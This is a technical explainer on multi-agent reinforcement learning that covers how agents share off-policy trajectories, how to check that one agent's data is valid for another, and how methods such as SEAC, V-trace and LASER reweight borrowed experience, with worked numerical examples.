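# Sharing off-policy trajectories between learning agents: sample efficiency, privacy and bandwidth

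## What it means for agents to share experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several agents learn at once, one can share experience by passing records of its attempts to another, which trains on them as well as on its own. The purpose is sample efficiency, since an agent that learns from others' attempts may need fewer of its own.

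Suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, are learning to work in a warehouse. Each must find a requested shelf, carry it to a delivery point and return it to an empty place. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) simulated such a warehouse in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each robot sees only a limited area and earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf. One run of the task, called an episode, lasts 500 time steps. Untrained robots move almost at random, so all four may go through many episodes without a reward before robot A happens to make a delivery. B, C and D must then each stumble on a delivery of their own unless A sends them its record, which gives them one example of a route that ends in a reward.

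### What the record contains

Robot A's record is a list of transitions. A transition is one step of experience: what the robot observed, the action it took, the reward it received and what it observed next. In the final transition of its delivery, A might observe that it is carrying a shelf and that the delivery point is directly ahead, move forward, receive a reward of 1, and then observe that it is standing on the delivery point. The transitions of one run, in order, make up a trajectory.

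The list leaves out A's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action for a given observation. B can see that A turned left at the third aisle, but not whether A nearly always turns left there or did so once by chance. If B's training method needs the probability of the action A took, A has to attach it to each transition.

To learn from the record, B needs a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given observation. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 1 that lies sixty steps ahead has a present value of 0.99⁶⁰, about 0.55. The agent improves its estimates by means of the TD error, where TD stands for temporal difference. As Castagna (2025) explains in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, methods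 of this family learn from the difference between estimates at two successive points in time:

δ = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

Here r is the reward, o the observation, o′ the next observation and V the value estimate. A positive δ means the outcome was better than estimated, so the agent raises V(o) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose every robot starts with estimates of zero and corrects them by half the TD error. Each transition B collects by wandering has a reward of zero and links two observations that B values at zero, so the TD error is zero and B learns nothing. The last transition in A's record has a TD error of 1, which raises B's estimate for the position just before the delivery to 0.5. When B goes through the record again, the transition one step earlier has a TD error of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, which raises the estimate there to about 0.25. Replaying the record forwards carries the value back along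 A's route one step per pass, while replaying it backwards carries the value all the way in a single pass. (A neural network starts with random estimates instead of zeros, so B's early TD errors would be noise, but they would still contain no information about deliveries.) A's record covers only one route, so if B starts from the opposite corner, it still has to find its own way to some point on that route.

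Many agents store their transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it, so they can learn from a rare success many times. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) gave each agent a buffer that held up to 20,000 transitions, from which it drew 32 for every learning step. To use agent A's experience, agent B only has to add A's transitions to its own buffer and train as before.

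Whether agent B can learn directly from agent A's experience depends on B's learning method. On-policy learning trains a policy only on data which that policy produced, while off-policy learning can also use data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy. All of A's data is off-policy for B, and strictly so are B's own older transitions, because B's policy has changed since it recorded them. The distinction matters because data depends on the policy that produced it. If A usually makes mistakes after turning left, its records will make turning left look poor, even for a robot that would have acted well afterwards. Q-learning, an off-policy method, avoids this problem by estimating a separate value for each action, assuming that the best available action follows. An on-policy method has to correct for the difference between the two policies.

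### Four learners in one warehouse

The mathematical description of the four robots is a Markov game with partial observation. In the formulation that Christianos and colleagues use, it consists of:

- a set of agents and a set of states;
- for each agent, a set of possible observations, a set of actions and a reward function;
- a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the agents' joint action;
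- a function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all agents together.

In the warehouse, the state is the position of every robot and shelf, plus the list of requests. Each robot must find the policy that maximises its own expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the episode, given the policies of the other three.

A observes only part of the state, so its record is incomplete. For example, an aisle looks the same to A whether or not C is waiting around the corner. The next state depends on all four agents' actions, so C's action partly determines what happens to A, but A's record doesn't include it. As C learns, it acts differently, and A's record gradually becomes outdated.

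Agents can also share experience when each acts in its own separate environment. Souza and colleagues trained two agents in parallel, each balancing a pole on its own simulated cart, so neither could disturb the other. Similarly, four robots in four identical warehouses would produce records of the same task, without interference from one another.

### Who can read whose data

Under independent learning, each robot has its own policy, trains only on its own transitions and treats the other three as part of the warehouse. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that such algorithms have no theoretical guarantee of finding the best policy in multi-agent settings, though earlier studies reported good performance in some domains and bad performance in others. Because independent learning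 is simple, it is a common baseline for more elaborate methods.

In central training with separate execution, one algorithm can read the data of all four robots during training, and afterwards each robot acts alone on its own observations. Methods of this kind often train a critic, a value network that takes in the observations and actions of all agents. Even so, the agents do not necessarily learn from one another's successes. Christianos and colleagues point out that MADDPG, a well-known method of this type, reinforces only actions that the agent itself tried. A's delivery would help to train the critics, but it would not directly make B more likely to do what A did.

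In decentralised training with a communication channel, each robot trains itself and can read its own data plus whatever the others send. Souza and colleagues use this setup. After each episode, an agent posts a request on a public board, and the other agent replies with a batch of up to 128 transitions, which the requesting agent adds to its buffer before the next episode. Neither agent can read the other's buffer. Castagna lets agents exchange experience while all of them are still learning and selects the most suitable source for each transfer, so the system needs no fixed expert.

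These arrangements determine which data each agent can read, but not how an algorithm uses it. In Shared Experience Actor-Critic (Christianos et al.), agents keep separate networks, as independent learners do, but each trains on the trajectories of all the others at every step. This requires either the data access that central training provides or enough bandwidth for the agents to send each other their trajectories.

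### Tan's hunters and prey

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early comparison of what agents might usefully send one another, Ming Tan (1993) asked whether cooperating agents would outperform the same number of independent ones, and what drawbacks cooperation would have. His agents were hunters that used Q-learning to learn to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. At every step, each hunter and each prey moved one cell up, down, left or right. A hunter perceived only the relative position of the nearest prey, and only within a limited visual field. Hunters received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every move without one. Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture.

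In the first experiments, the agents shared sensations. A scout that could not catch prey reported its moves and what it saw to a single hunter. The hunter then needed fewer steps to catch its prey, and the gain was larger when the scout could see further. Next, two hunters scouted for each other. With the widest of three visual fields, they beat independent hunters in training and in later tests. With the narrowest, they did worse in training and no better in the tests, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

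To test sharing policies and episodes, Tan used two hunters and one prey that either hunter could catch alone. In one version, both hunters used and updated a single policy. In another, they kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, a hunter that caught the prey sent the entire episode to its partner, which replayed it from start to finish and updated its own values as if it had made the catch itself. This is a small version of the warehouse case, and Q-learning could use the borrowed episode without any correction. All of these versions learned faster than independent hunters over the 500 trials Tan plotted. Episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey helped most. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the other versions was better than another.

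Independent hunters learned more slowly but eventually reached the same level of performance. Only sharing sensations raised the final level, in joint tasks where two hunters had to close in on a prey together. Hunters that could perceive their partners learned more slowly at first than independent ones, because the extra input gave them more situations to learn about, but they overtook the independent hunters later in runs of up to 10,000 trials. Agents that share sensations must keep communicating to use them when choosing actions, while agents that share episodes can stop after training because they use the episodes only to learn.

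Tan also compared how much communication each method requires. When hunters share episodes, the average traffic per hunter per step is at most the number of bits in one sensation, action and reward, multiplied by the number of other hunters. When they share policies, each exchange transmits the whole policy, so traffic is low only if policies are small or exchanges are rare. In his view, episodes had the further advantage that hunters with different visual fields could use them, provided each could interpret what it received, whereas sharing policies required hunters of the same kind.

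Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite an upper bound on the gain from cooperation that Steven Whitehead derived in 1991 for fully observable problems. Under this bound, K agents that each learn for N steps can do at best as well as one agent that learns for K × N steps. Their own agents pursued short-lived opportunities on a 20-by-20 grid that they could only partly observe. These agents exceeded the bound when each had a separate world. When they shared one world, cooperating agents did much worse than independent learners, which Berenji and Vengerov attribute to a loss of diversity. Their agents used one common policy, so the result is a weaker warning for agents that exchange records but keep their own policies. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) still uses grid pursuit as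 a test bed, comparing independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey task with limits on speed and stamina.

### The central claim and its two assumptions

The case for sharing trajectories is that each agent needs less interaction and has nothing extra to learn. B keeps the same policy and value networks and, apart from a correction for off-policy data, updates them in the same way, but with more data. Other forms of cooperation give the agents something new to learn. A critic for joint actions must estimate values for combinations of actions, and four robots with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Learning to communicate, which *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) lists among five common approaches to cooperative problems, requires agents to work out what to send and what incoming messages mean.

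Sharing experience takes extra computation and does not always help. B now processes four trajectories at each update instead of one. In the simulations of Christianos and colleagues, this added less than 3% to the running time, not counting any radio link between real robots. In the work of Souza and colleagues, two pole-balancing agents that exchanged randomly chosen transitions did no better than a single agent.

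The claim also assumes that B is allowed to read A's private trajectory. Nobody is likely to object to this inside a simulation, or in a warehouse with one owner. But if the robots belong to rival firms that rent space in the same building, A's trajectory reveals which shelves its owner's customers ordered from and when, and camera images may show the people who work there.

The other assumption is that the robots can move all this data. Each robot produces 500 transitions per episode, and if each sends them separately to the other three, the network carries 6,000 transitions. Each transition ends with the observation that begins the next, so a sensible format sends that observation only once. Even so, with camera images of 100 kilobytes each, the four robots exchange about 600 megabytes per episode. Forty robots would exchange about 78 gigabytes, 130 times as much.

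## Checking that one agent's experience is valid data for another

Robot B treats each transition it receives from robot A as a prediction that a given action, taken after a given observation, leads to a given reward and next observation. If the prediction is wrong for B, B learns something false, and more of A's data only makes B learn it faster. A builder should therefore check that the data is valid for B before working on bandwidth or privacy. The first checks need only the robots' specifications, while the later ones require some thought about how the robots affect one another.

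### Inputs, actions and the environment's response

For agent B to learn from agent A's experience, B's networks must accept A's observations as input, and B must be able to take A's actions. Lahire (2024), in *Samples Sharing and Prioritization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an experience can help another agent only if that agent can also take the action it records.

Identical formats do not guarantee identical meanings. Suppose both robots produce a 3-by-3 map of their surroundings, but A's map turns with the robot while B's always has north at the top. The arrays have the same shape, so training runs without an error message, and B learns to turn the wrong way. (Language models whose tokenizers cut text into different units have a similar problem.)

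The environment must also respond to both robots in the same way. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a game "anonymous" if all agents have the same observation and action spaces and the environment reacts identically to their actions. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) expresses the same idea for two agents by saying that the labels "agent 1" and "agent 2" carry no physical meaning. In the warehouse, worn wheels on B would break anonymity, and so would a door that opens only for A. Agents in an anonymous game may still behave differently, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out, so A could serve the left aisles while B serves the right ones.

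Both robots must have the same reward function. Lahire counts this as part of anonymity, but it should be checked separately, because identical robots can work for different owners. If each robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a shelf that its own firm's customers ordered, A's delivery of shelf 12 may have a reward of 0 for B.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of ways agents can differ: what they observe, how the environment changes their state, how they change the environment, their objectives and their policies. The first four can make one agent's data invalid for another, but a difference in policy only makes the data off-policy, which a training method can correct. However, the paper's definitions compare two agents in the same overall state, so read literally they would count even identical robots as different.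 A and B see different shelves when they stand in different aisles, and when A makes a delivery only A earns the reward. A useful test has to compare A's experience with what B would experience in A's place.

### Swapping two robots on a grid

In an appendix to their paper, Christianos and colleagues do this with a function f that swaps the agents. They derive the training rule of Shared Experience Actor-Critic for two agents that observe the full state, and they make two assumptions. Reward independence means that a robot's reward depends on the state, its own action and the next state, whatever action the other robot took. Symmetry means that there is a function f which turns any state into one where the robots have changed places, and that rewards and transition probabilities follow the swap. Let A take action a and B take action b in state s, which leads to state s′. With A's action listed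 first in each pair, symmetry requires:

Rᴮ(f(s), (b, a), f(s′)) = Rᴬ(s, (a, b), s′)

P(f(s′) | f(s), (b, a)) = P(s′ | s, (a, b))

Here Rᴬ and Rᴮ are the two reward functions and P is the probability of the next state.

For example, suppose two robots move on a 3-by-3 grid whose cells are labelled (column, row), with rows numbered upwards. The delivery point is at (3,1). Both robots carry requested shelves, and a robot earns a reward of 1 when it moves onto the delivery point.

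1. In the recorded transition, A stands at (2,1) and B at (1,2). A moves right and B moves up. A reaches (3,1) and earns 1, while B reaches (1,3) and earns nothing.
2. Swap the robots. In f(s), B stands at (2,1) and A at (1,2). The delivery point stays where it was.
3. Swap the actions, so that B moves right and A moves up.
4. Compare the results. B reaches (3,1) and A reaches (1,3), which is the recorded next state with the robots exchanged. B earns the 1 that A earned before.

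Both equations hold for this transition, so it shows what B would experience in A's place. They have to hold for every state and pair of actions. In a simulator, a builder can test this by running the swapped case for a random sample of states and comparing the results.

Real robots send observations instead of full states, so B must also observe in f(s) what A observed in s. In the example, A sees the delivery point one cell to its right and the other robot one cell to the left and one up. B sees the same thing from the same cell. The condition fails if both robots' observations list A's position first and B's second. A's record then contains the positions (2,1) and (1,2), a move to the right and a reward of 1. B interprets these positions as its partner being next to the delivery point and itself being at (1,2), so it learns to move right whenever its partner is about to deliver. Each robot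 should therefore list its own position first.

In *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) state the swap conditions for any number of agents. In their main example, a team must cover a set of landmarks, and the conditions hold because each agent observes the landmarks and its teammates relative to its own position. *MASkillBlender* (2026), a paper on teams of humanoid robots, uses a version of the definition in which each agent may see only part of the state.

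If a swap test fails, the data need a closer look but may still be useful. Wang and Lawry (2026) prove in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* that if a swap preserves transitions, observations and rewards separately, it also preserves the value of every policy. The converse is false, as they show with a game in which swapping two agents changes some transition probabilities but leaves all values the same, because the altered transitions lead to the same expected rewards and the same distribution of observations.

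Where no simulator exists, Hu and colleagues estimate the differences between agents from data. They train a network to predict what happens to each agent, with the agent's number as one of the inputs, and measure how much the network's internal representation changes when that number changes. In a test with two groups of two agents, the change was much smaller between agents in the same group than between agents in different groups.

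### The other robot's policy

Even with both assumptions in place, the derivation has a gap. B needs to know what happens on average when B stands in A's place and A stands in B's. The data come from the opposite arrangement, so two policies are wrong: A chose the action that B is now learning about, and B chose the partner's action. An importance weight divides the probability of an action under the policy that should have chosen it by its probability under the policy that did. The full correction is the product of two such weights:

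[πᴮ(a | f(s)) / πᴬ(a | s)] × [πᴬ(b | f(s)) / πᴮ(b | s)]

Shared Experience Actor-Critic uses only the first factor. Christianos and colleagues write the expectation as though A's policy had also produced the partner's action, but B's policy produced it in the recorded episode. Reward independence allows them to drop that action from the reward, but the action still influences the next state.

Suppose two robots, A and B, meet at a narrow doorway, and a robot earns 1 for getting through. B gives way with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.3. In A's records, moving forward succeeds nine times in ten. If B learns from these records, it will value moving forward at about 0.9, although it would succeed against A only three times in ten. This happens even though both formal assumptions hold, since the doorway is the same for both robots and the next state shows who got through. The second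 factor corrects the estimate by giving records in which the partner gave way a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the others a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. In ten records, the nine successes then have a total weight of 3 and the one failure has a weight of 7, so the average falls to 0.3.

This matters more when the policies differ more. In Christianos and colleagues' experiments, most weights for the receiver's own action lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents had similar policies and the missing factor was probably modest too. That is less reassuring for robots that have settled into different roles. With four robots, one can swap A and B and leave C and D in place. The actions of C and D then need a correction only if C and D treat A differently from B.

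To compute the second factor, B needs the probability that A would have taken action b in the same situation. B has its own probability of taking b, but not A's. A central training program can look up A's probability in A's policy, but if the agents are separate robots, A would have to send it to B.

### Rewards for joint action

Reward independence may not hold in two of the tasks that Christianos and colleagues used. In level-based foraging, agents and food items have levels, and agents can load an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents that load an item together split the reward in proportion to their levels. Suppose the only item has level 2. A level-2 agent earns 1 if it loads the item alone, but 2/3 if a level-1 agent helps. The state, the level-2 agent's action and the next state are the same in both cases, so reward independence fails.

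In the predator task, at least two of the three predators must be next to the prey for each to earn a reward of 1. The assumption formally holds, because the next state shows which predators are next to the prey, but whether a step towards the prey earns a reward still depends on what the other predators do.

In both tasks, B's training credits the receiver's action with a result that needed two agents. As at the doorway, the error is small if A, in B's place, would have acted as B did. Sharing still worked despite this error. In a foraging variant where all agents had to load each item at the same time, two agents that shared experience collected 64% of the food on average, against 37% for independent learners.

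A common team reward is a worse case, even though the agents' rewards match exactly. Wang and Lawry describe a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the number the first agent chose. When the first plays 1 and the second plays 0, the second agent's record shows that playing 0 earned 1. If the first agent trains on that record, it learns to play 0, which earns nothing. Lahire suspects, but has not tested, that sharing helps less under a team reward because it is even harder to work out which agent earned the reward.

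### When the other agents keep learning

Transitions in a replay buffer can also go out of date. If A recorded a passage through the doorway while B was still learning to give way, the record may be misleading a thousand episodes later, even for A. Agents that store one another's transitions in buffers have this problem. Shared Experience Actor-Critic largely avoids it because its agents train on each batch as soon as they have collected it.

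*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) explains why stored transitions become misleading as other agents learn. When an agent treats the others as part of the environment, the value of its action is defined as an average over their possible actions, weighted by the probabilities in their policies. As the others learn, those probabilities change, and the stored transitions no longer average to the right value. Earlier researchers had switched replay off or kept only recent data, which gave up much of replay's benefit.

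Foerster and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first stores the probability of the other agents' actions with each transition and later multiplies the training loss by the current probability divided by the stored one. Shared Experience Actor-Critic lacks this kind of factor, which is applied here to an agent's own old data. The second remedy, called a "fingerprint", adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate (the share of random actions) to each observation, so that the agent's network can learn different values for different stages of training.

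They tested the weights and the fingerprint in StarCraft, with teams of three or five marines and a separate agent for each marine. Plain replay beat no replay in every case. With a network that had no memory, the weights helped slightly and the fingerprint helped a great deal. With a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, neither helped the teams of three, apparently because random-looking behaviour was enough for the network to identify a record as coming from early in training. The fingerprint still helped the teams of five.

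The weights did so little because a small share of the records had nearly all the total weight. A co-player that acts at random chooses each of five actions with probability 0.2. Late in training, with an exploration rate of 0.02, it takes its best action with probability 0.984 and each of the others with probability 0.004. Of 100 early records, about 80 now have a weight of 0.02 and about 20 have a weight of 4.92, so a fifth of the data has 98% of the total weight. With three such co-players, fewer than 1% of the records show all three taking their current best actions, and each of those records has a weight of about 119. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

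Several other remedies followed. *Lenient multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2017) made agents more forgiving of bad outcomes in stored data, though less so as training went on. Another remedy is a critic that takes in every agent's action. *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025) explains that the environment stays stationary for a learner that knows all the actions, even while policies change. Robots that exchange only their own records cannot use such a critic. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions models of the other agents and newer methods that adapt quickly when a teammate's policy changes suddenly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still suggests storing a fingerprint with each transition, such as the iteration, exploration rate or policy version. For shared data, the fingerprint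 has to identify the co-players' policies as well as the sender's. One iteration number is enough if all four robots update in step, but if each updates at its own pace, A should attach a version number for every robot it worked alongside.

A large TD error is not evidence that a record is valid. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that once an agent has adapted to a changed environment, transitions from before the change often have higher TD errors, so an agent that prioritises high-error transitions may train mostly on obsolete data. Methods that use TD error to choose which experience to share have the same problem, because a record from a robot with different wheels will also produce large errors.

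### Repairing a partial mismatch

If only the rewards differ, the receiver can recompute them. B keeps A's observations and actions but replaces the reward in each transition using its own reward function. The reward for A's delivery of shelf 12 drops from 1 to 0 if B's firm has no order for that shelf. The reward may rise from 0 to 1 for a transition in which A carried a different shelf across B's delivery point. This works only if the record contains everything B's reward depends on. For example, B can't recompute a foraging reward without knowing who else was loading.

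Relabelling also leaves the transitions unchanged. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information*, Zamboni, Brunetti and Restelli (2025) derive an error bound for agents that learn from stored data covering only part of the team. It has separate terms for reward errors and transition errors, and the transition term has a multiplier of γ/(1 − γ) relative to the reward term, which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The bound describes the worst case, and its errors come from missing information rather than different bodies, but it suggests that correct rewards help little if the robots move differently. A builder who replaces individual rewards with a weighted team reward should repeat the swap test, since Wang and Lawry show that this change can create or destroy a symmetry.

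If the agents have different roles, adding an agent identifier to the observation distinguishes their data. Chen and colleagues discuss a game in which all agents see the same state and earn a reward only if the first half of them play 0 and the second half play 1. If the second half learned from the first half's successful trajectories, they would learn to play 0, which is the wrong action for them. Including the agent's number in the observation removes this conflict but also most of the benefit of sharing, because the shared data then shows the second half only a role they never play.

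Gerstgrasser and colleagues solved this for the two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders, where each player has a fixed colour. They added a coloured bar at the bottom of the image to show which player the agent controls, so that each record has a clear meaning. They also randomly assigned the agents to players in every episode, so that both agents need to know both roles. To check that these changes had not favoured their method, they also linked two separate single-player games, where the problem does not arise.

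### A checklist and a case that fails it

For a given sender and receiver, a builder can ask:

1. Can the receiver read the observations and take the actions, and do they mean the same to it?
2. If the two agents exchange places and actions, do the next state and the observations follow the swap?
3. Would the receiver earn the same reward, or can it compute its own from the record?
4. Would the sender, in the receiver's place, act roughly as the receiver did?
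5. Are the other agents' policies close to what they were at the time of recording, or does a version label show the difference?

Adversarial Pursuit, another game that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, has four predators and eight prey. A predator earns 1 for tagging a prey, and the prey loses 1. If a prey trains on a predator's record of a successful chase without relabelling, it learns that closing in on the other team is rewarded. The record is still invalid after relabelling because it also fails the second check. A prey that moves next to a predator does not tag it and may be tagged itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the prey share only with other prey.

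## Training on trajectories that other agents produced

Even when A's data passes every check, it contains the actions A chose, and B would have chosen differently. A method that improves B's policy directly has to estimate how well B's actions turn out on average, weighted by how often B takes them, but the actions in A's data appear as often as A took them.

### Reweighting the sender's actions

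Suppose turning left at a junction is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0. B turns left with probability 0.6, so the junction is worth 0.6 to B. A turns left half the time, so a plain average over A's records gives 0.5.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy's probability. Let π be the trained policy, μ the behaviour policy and g(a) any quantity that depends on the action, such as its value:

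Σ π(a) g(a) = Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × g(a)

The left side is the average of g under the trained policy. The right side is the average of g over the behaviour policy's actions, with each value multiplied by the importance weight in square brackets. A's left turns therefore count 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times and its right turns 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times. In ten of A's records, the five left turns contribute 5 × 1.2 = 6, and dividing by ten gives the correct answer, 0.6.

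The identity holds only if μ(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is. If A never turns left, its records contain no left turns to reweight, so B can't learn anything about turning left from them.

### The update in Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) applies one such weight to every transition from another agent. As in other actor-critic methods, each agent trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). Christianos and colleagues define two losses that agent i minimises, where k stands for each of the other agents.

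Policy loss = −log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) δᵢ − λ Σₖ wₖ log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) δₖ

Value loss = (Vᵢ(oᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ (Vᵢ(oₖ) − yₖ)²

The terms are:

- wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ), the importance weight.
- yₖ = rₖ + γVᵢ(o′ₖ), the value that the reward and next observation imply.
- δₖ = yₖ − Vᵢ(oₖ), the TD error. The receiver computes it with its own value function, so the same transition can be a pleasant surprise to B and old news to A.
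- λ, a coefficient that sets how much the other agents' data counts.

In each loss, the part before λ is ordinary actor-critic learning on the agent's own data. Minimising the policy loss makes an action more probable if its TD error is positive and less probable if the error is negative. The agent treats wₖ, δₖ and yₖ as constants when computing the gradient. If an automatic differentiation library also differentiates the weight, the update will differ from the one Christianos and colleagues derive.

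Take the last transition of A's delivery, and suppose that B's only choices there are to move forward or to wait. A moved forward, which it does with probability 0.5, and earned 1. B would move forward with probability 0.3. It values the position before the delivery at 0.2 and the one after it at 0. With λ = 1, B's update goes as follows:

1. The importance weight is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.
2. The implied value is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the TD error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
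3. If B corrects its values by half the weighted error, its estimate rises from 0.2 by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, to 0.44. Without the weight it would have risen to 0.6.
4. Let h be the logarithm of the odds that B moves forward, now ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The derivative of log π with respect to h is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With a step size of 1, h rises by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.34, to −0.51.
5. B now moves forward with probability 0.37 instead of 0.3.

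B has become more likely to make a delivery without having made one. If B had given the forward move a probability of only 0.05, the weight would have been 0.1 and the record would hardly have changed B's policy. The weight is smallest for good moves that B would almost never try, even though B most needs to learn about those moves.

Christianos and colleagues set λ to 1 and found similar performance across a wide range of values. Performance fell as λ approached 0, where SEAC becomes independent learning. But their tasks had only two to four learning agents, and the losses sum the other agents' terms instead of averaging them. A robot's own share of the terms therefore falls from one quarter in a fleet of four to one fortieth in a fleet of forty. A builder with a large fleet should test λ again, perhaps starting from a value that shrinks as the number of senders grows.

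### How quickly the useful sample shrinks

Importance-weighted estimates are correct on average, but when the two policies differ, a few records get most of the weight and the estimate becomes noisy. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) measures the lost precision by the effective sample size, the number of records from the trained policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. A common approximation is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a record's weight. Because the weights average 1, the effective sample size is about the number of records divided by the mean squared weight.

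| Trained policy | Behaviour policy | Weights | Mean squared weight | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.04 | 96% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 9 and 0.11 | 8.11 | 12% |

In the second case, about ten of every hundred records contain the action that the trained policy prefers. Those ten have 90% of the total weight. The other ninety give B very little information, but B still has to receive and process them.

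SEAC's agents stayed close to the first case. If all their importance weights had been between 0.5 and 1.5, as most were, the effective sample size would have been at least 80% of the actual sample size. The agents' policies were similar partly because SEAC trains them on the same data. Christianos and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the networks' random starting values and to a term in the loss that rewards each agent for keeping its policy varied.

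The loss from weighting compounds when one target covers several steps. SEAC's loss functions above use one reward per target, but in the experiments each target summed five rewards. Weighting only the first action would leave the other four uncorrected. Multiplying the weights for all five actions gives a mean squared weight of 1.04⁵ = 1.22 in the mild case and 8.11⁵, about 35,000, in the severe one. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) shares data between agents by weighting the return of a whole trajectory, which multiplies the weights for every step. For a warehouse episode of 500 steps, even the mild difference would give a mean squared weight above 300 million.

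### Which situations the data covers

Weighting each step separately avoids this explosion but corrects less, because each weight accounts only for which action the agent took after a given observation, not for how often that observation comes up.

If A spends 90% of its time in the left aisles and B divides its time equally between left and right, then 90% of A's transitions still come from the left aisles after weighting. B's neural network uses the same parameters for every observation, so it would fit the left aisles at the expense of the right ones. This would not happen if B kept a separate estimate for each observation. To also correct for how often A visits each place, B would have to multiply each step's weight by the weights of all the earlier steps, because those steps determine whether B would have reached that place.

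Most off-policy methods don't correct for the mismatch in how often the two policies visit each state. Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, do so by estimating the ratio between the two frequencies. In their simulations, this found considerably better policies than several strong methods without the correction. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) gives a partial theoretical justification for omitting the correction. Its analysis covers an algorithm that starts with strong pressure to keep trying every action and relaxes it slowly, so the justification depends on continued exploration.

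Much of the benefit of sharing experience comes from the mismatch. A's delivery is useful to B because B rarely gets near the delivery point. Suppose the route has sixty steps and B is 10% less likely than A to take each of them. A full correction would weight the last transition by 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, and B would learn almost nothing from it. SEAC uses only the per-step weight, 0.9, so B can learn from useful situations that its own policy would rarely produce. The weight corrects only for how likely B is to take A's action in those situations.

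### Truncated weights in V-trace

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, needed a correction for many steps whose variance stayed bounded. Their system trains a single agent with many actors, which are copies of the agent that collect data on separate machines. By the time a trajectory reaches the central learner, the learner's policy may be several updates ahead of the one that produced it. Their correction, V-trace, puts a ceiling on the weights. For a trajectory that starts at step s, the value target is:

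vₛ = V(oₛ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ × … × cₜ₋₁) ρₜ δₜ

Both cₜ and ρₜ are the importance weight at step t, capped at a maximum. The product of the c's determines how much the temporal-difference error at step t changes the value estimate at step s, so the cap on c affects only the speed of learning. The cap on ρ, written ρ̄, affects which values the estimates converge to. If ρ̄ is finite, they converge to the values of a policy between the trained policy π and the behaviour policy μ. This policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to the smaller of ρ̄μ(a) and π(a).

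In the severe case from the table, with the usual ceiling of 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for both actions, so V-trace estimates the value of a policy that chooses each action half the time. If the first action is worth 1 and the second 0, the trained policy's true value is 0.9, but V-trace converges to 0.5 however much data there is. In return, the weight of 9 falls to 1, and the share of the sample that counts rises from 12% to 36%.

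This bias is small when the behaviour policy is only a few updates old. But the policies of two agents that have learned different routes through a warehouse may differ far more than those of a learner and its delayed copies.

### Own data and a trust region in LASER

Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) studied this larger gap in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*. Their agent, LASER, learns from a replay buffer that several separately trained agents write to and read from.

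Truncation can bias the policy as well as the value estimates. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 5, the sender takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the receiver still takes each with probability 0.5. The better action should have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, but truncation reduces this to 1. Its apparent value therefore falls from 5 to 1, while the other action's stays at 2, and the receiver learns to prefer the worse action.

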